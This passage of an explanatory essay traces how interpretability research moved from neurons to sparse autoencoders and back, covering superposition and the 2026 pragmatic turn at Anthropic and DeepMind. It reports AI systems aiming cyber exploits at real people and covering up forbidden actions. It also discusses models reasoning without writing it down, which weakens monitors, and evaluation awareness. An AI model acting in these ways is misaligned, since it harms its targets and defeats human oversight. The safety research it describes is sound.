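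Still, this is a small part of a large model. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the team expected to understand less than the remaining third. The obvious next step was to interpret the MLP neurons one at a time, as the Clarity team had done with InceptionV1, but this had mostly failed.

The residual stream was hard to study too. It has no natural set of units to inspect, because the model would behave identically if all the stream's vectors were rotated together. Many neurons also have to share its dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

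### From Dallas to Austin

In response, Anthropic stopped using neurons as the basic unit. After working on small examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the team used sparse autoencoders to extract features spread over many neurons. In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* notes of July 2025, Olah returned to the 2021 framework and pointed out that its authors had no way to extract features when they wrote it.

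By then the team had also connected such features into circuits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained a second network with about 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers. They then drew attribution graphs for individual prompts. Each graph shows the active features and how strongly each one contributes to later features and to the answer.

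In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the words "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both sets of features then activate others that make the word "Austin" more likely. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with something more like a memorised association.

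The researchers tested this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". *Zoom In* had asked for this kind of test.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that, by their own judgment, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure does not measure how much of Claude they understood.

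Another limitation is that attribution graphs break the MLP layers into features but take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. For a prompt that depends mainly on where heads attend, the graph may miss the interesting part. This is nearly the reverse of the gap in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues could explain where attention heads attend but could say little about the MLP layers.

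### Why two teams changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was the first of the two teams to announce that it had moved away from full reverse engineering. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was the second author of the 2021 framework. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), he and seven colleagues wrote that over the previous year they had turned to problems they could work on directly and that mattered for making advanced AI go well.

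The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have results that can be checked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then testing the results on a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. The team called on researchers in industry and academia who share its goals to do the same.

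Nanda changed direction partly because he doubted the original goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described case studies that had influenced him, including Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

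A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced the change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write. Much safety monitoring relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning, and Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, monitors will have to inspect the activations directly.

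The team also has real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Finding the cause often means working out what the model was representing when it acted, which interpretability is well suited to do. Lindsey also wrote that Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

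The two changes are similar in direction but argued differently. Nanda had come to doubt that full understanding was attainable, whereas Lindsey argued mostly from what current models do and what safety researchers need. They also differ on method. DeepMind's team listed reading a model's written reasoning among the simple techniques to try first. A year later, one of Anthropic's main reasons for looking inside the model was that this technique was becoming less reliable. That is consistent with DeepMind's advice, which allows for more complex tools when simple ones fail, but it suggests that simple ones will fail more often.

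Both teams have also moved somewhat from the Clarity team's 2020 position. Olah and his co-authors had not wanted to judge explanations by their usefulness, which is what proxy tasks measure. Using these tasks is reasonable for a team that has to catch misbehaviour in this year's models, but a monitor can perform well on a proxy task even if its builders are wrong about why it works. Lindsey's plan still includes some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

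## The car-and-dog circuit and the dispute over superposition

Anthropic stopped using neurons as its basic unit of analysis because of superposition, an idea that began with one circuit in InceptionV1. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found the circuit in 2019. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew their interpretation and argued that researchers should go back to studying neurons directly.

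### Two puzzles in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* illustrated the problem with 4e:55, a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues wrote that it was not responding to "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars. Such neurons threatened the whole method, because a weight between two of them has no single meaning.

The car circuit seemed to explain where polysemantic neurons come from. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. The next layer, where Olah and colleagues expected a similar neuron, instead spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detected other things, particularly dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else and then mixed them up again, so the team concluded that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate".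 They argued that mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

### Storing three features in two neurons

A small example shows why this could work. The outputs of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Two features fit easily, because each can have an axis to itself. To store three, the network can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

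a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds its vector to the neurons' outputs. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the outputs by that feature's coordinates and adds up the results. There are three cases:

- If only a is active, the readouts for a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as InceptionV1's neurons do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
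- If a and b are both active, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the negative is removed, the right two features remain, but at half strength.
- If all three are active, the vectors cancel out and nothing can be read.

The frequency of errors therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. When features are rare, representing a third feature that would otherwise have to be left out is worth the occasional errors. Larger networks can gain much more, because n neurons allow only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

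The example does need outputs that can go below zero, which InceptionV1's neurons can't produce. It is closer to a transformer's residual stream.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's 2022 study, showed that training can produce such arrangements. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into too few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the networks kept only the most important ones, but when the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, sometimes in regular shapes like the triangle above. Because the researchers had designed the features and limited the dimensions, the study could not show how much real networks rely on superposition.

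### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

If a network does pack features this way, its neurons are the wrong thing to inspect, and researchers have to recover the features first. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. It takes a layer's activations x and computes a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the list, x̂ = Vf + d. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offsets b and d to minimise

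‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's team used this method to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. A rater scored the neurons and features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the features scored much higher.

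OpenAI's study of GPT-2, which Cammarata started, reached a similar conclusion about neurons that year. The researchers tested how well a model could predict a neuron's activity from GPT-4's description alone. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

Sparse autoencoders replaced apparently unreadable units with readable ones, but the replacements were inexact, which was a serious weakness. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model much worse. Its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's autoencoders, basically agreed, but also wanted to judge them by how well people could explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that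 the field didn't know how to evaluate them, though he guessed that they could still be useful.

### Cammarata's case for going back to neurons

Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis and begins with the car circuit. If the network were storing a car signal among dog neurons for later use, some later neuron would have to recover it, but Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons. The car circuit was also the only circuit of its kind that the team published. Cammarata never saw another, and he knows of none found by anyone else.

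He agrees that the last layer of InceptionV1 was almost unreadable, but he blames the weak tools of the time and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons became coarser, so that a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for many specific cars. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the experiment could easily have produced the opposite result. "Easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, but only a very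 generous judge would rate an almost unreadable layer as fully readable.

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixed neurons result from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later it also detected "diy", and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Each step was reasonable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

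The two explanations lead to different predictions about which features should share a neuron. Superposition allows almost any features to share one as long as they rarely interfere, while recursive generalization requires each new feature to be close to something the neuron already detects. But a determined observer can connect almost any two features through enough intermediate steps, so recursive generalization is convincing only where someone has tracked the neuron during training. Cammarata did this for InceptionV1 too. He retrained the original architecture, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them begin to detect closely related features.

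He also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in this kind of model can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and tests, and splitting each neuron into two poles makes a single job easier to find, so the difference can't be read as an improvement. The result also depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. Cammarata acknowledges this, and he wanted to leave out an overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

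Some of the difference is probably due to better tools. For example, one neuron that responded to the *Titanic* was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text, so the neuron appeared to have unrelated functions as well.

### Goodfire's follow-up

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, took a more systematic approach in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons, the "experts", for each token. They tested three ways in which neurons could have proved unworkable as a unit of study.

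When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's many weak activations matter less than its few strong ones, which partly answers the old worry about the small weights in InceptionV1. However, Bushnaq's warning that a small rise in loss can be equivalent to throwing away a lot of training also applies here.

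Another concern was that neurons might have too many different roles. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

Finally, neurons might have been hard to describe accurately. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. In a better test, the descriptions were good enough to guide the writing of new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers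 switched neurons off and replaced them with activity predicted from the descriptions, they reversed 73% of the repairable damage, though this test covered only strong activations.

Tests like these are much better evidence than a feeling that a neuron makes sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper collects similar failures from AI, where several methods, including sparse autoencoders, had produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

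Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that models are readable. The Information reported that Goodfire and OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. This makes independent replication more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

### Was the 2020 example misread?

It probably was. *Zoom In* showed the car signal spreading into dog neurons and explained how the network could recover it, but did not identify a later neuron that did so. Without one, the example shows only that car and dog neurons are connected. Cammarata's claim is easy to refute if it is wrong, because InceptionV1 is public and finding one neuron that collects the signal would be enough. If he is right, information about cars must reach the output by another route, because the network can tell several kinds of car apart.

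The evidence on neuron 4e:55 is less clear. According to a Newsroom America article of October 2026, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cars and cats. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had specifically denied that the two shared anything. The Clarity team's work on curves suggests that researchers could settle this by drawing V shapes with no cat or car in them and seeing whether the neuron fires. A complete explanation would also have to cover the neuron's response to cat legs.

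Even if 4e:55 responds to unrelated features, that wouldn't prove superposition. An informal research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three other ways neurons can become polysemantic. In the simplest, a network stores two features along diagonal directions across two neurons, such as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each feature affects both neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. Both neurons are polysemantic even though the network has no more features than neurons.

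### Does superposition occur elsewhere?

The loss of its first example doesn't refute superposition, which the toy networks certainly learned. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more. If the neurons used superposition as well, she argues, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

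This is plausible, and it would explain how both sides could be partly right. But her case is mostly theoretical. The measurement she cites comes from Goodfire, whose method for breaking up a model's weights found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers.

An Anthropic fellowship project also provides evidence, though it isn't an official reply to Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

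In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than the original complaint that neurons fire for unrelated inputs, but it suggests that researchers overestimated the problem by studying only the inputs.

A single neuron is not always the right unit, as Gorton's work on the missing curve detectors showed. But the neurons that combined to fill those gaps were all related to curves, so the result fits Cammarata's picture better than it fits arbitrary packing.

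### Do readable neurons explain behaviour?

Critics of the essay mostly focused on this question. The same news article, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported that one admirer called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. He wasn't defending sparse autoencoders, which he had already criticised in *Methodological disaster zone* for doing worse than simple baselines on a test called AxBench.

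Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In his view, the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure can only be a rough guess, but it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which refers to how many parts have a clear job rather than how much of the whole anyone understands. Olah had made a similar distinction when he compared pictures of neurons to the variable names in a program. Nanda's doubts about full understanding also still stand, since they would apply even to a model with perfectly labelled neurons.

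The number of parts is itself a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire found in its single mixture-of-experts model. But the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would mean examining far more of them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admired Goodfire's work but added that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' unpublished architectures.

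Facts also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a large number of them to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the process is readable in principle, but a researcher still has to work out how the neurons combine.

Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without extra training. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model.

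The same study examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped show how. This is a better argument for studying neurons than any overall score, because it explains something about a model's behaviour that can't be seen from its answers alone.
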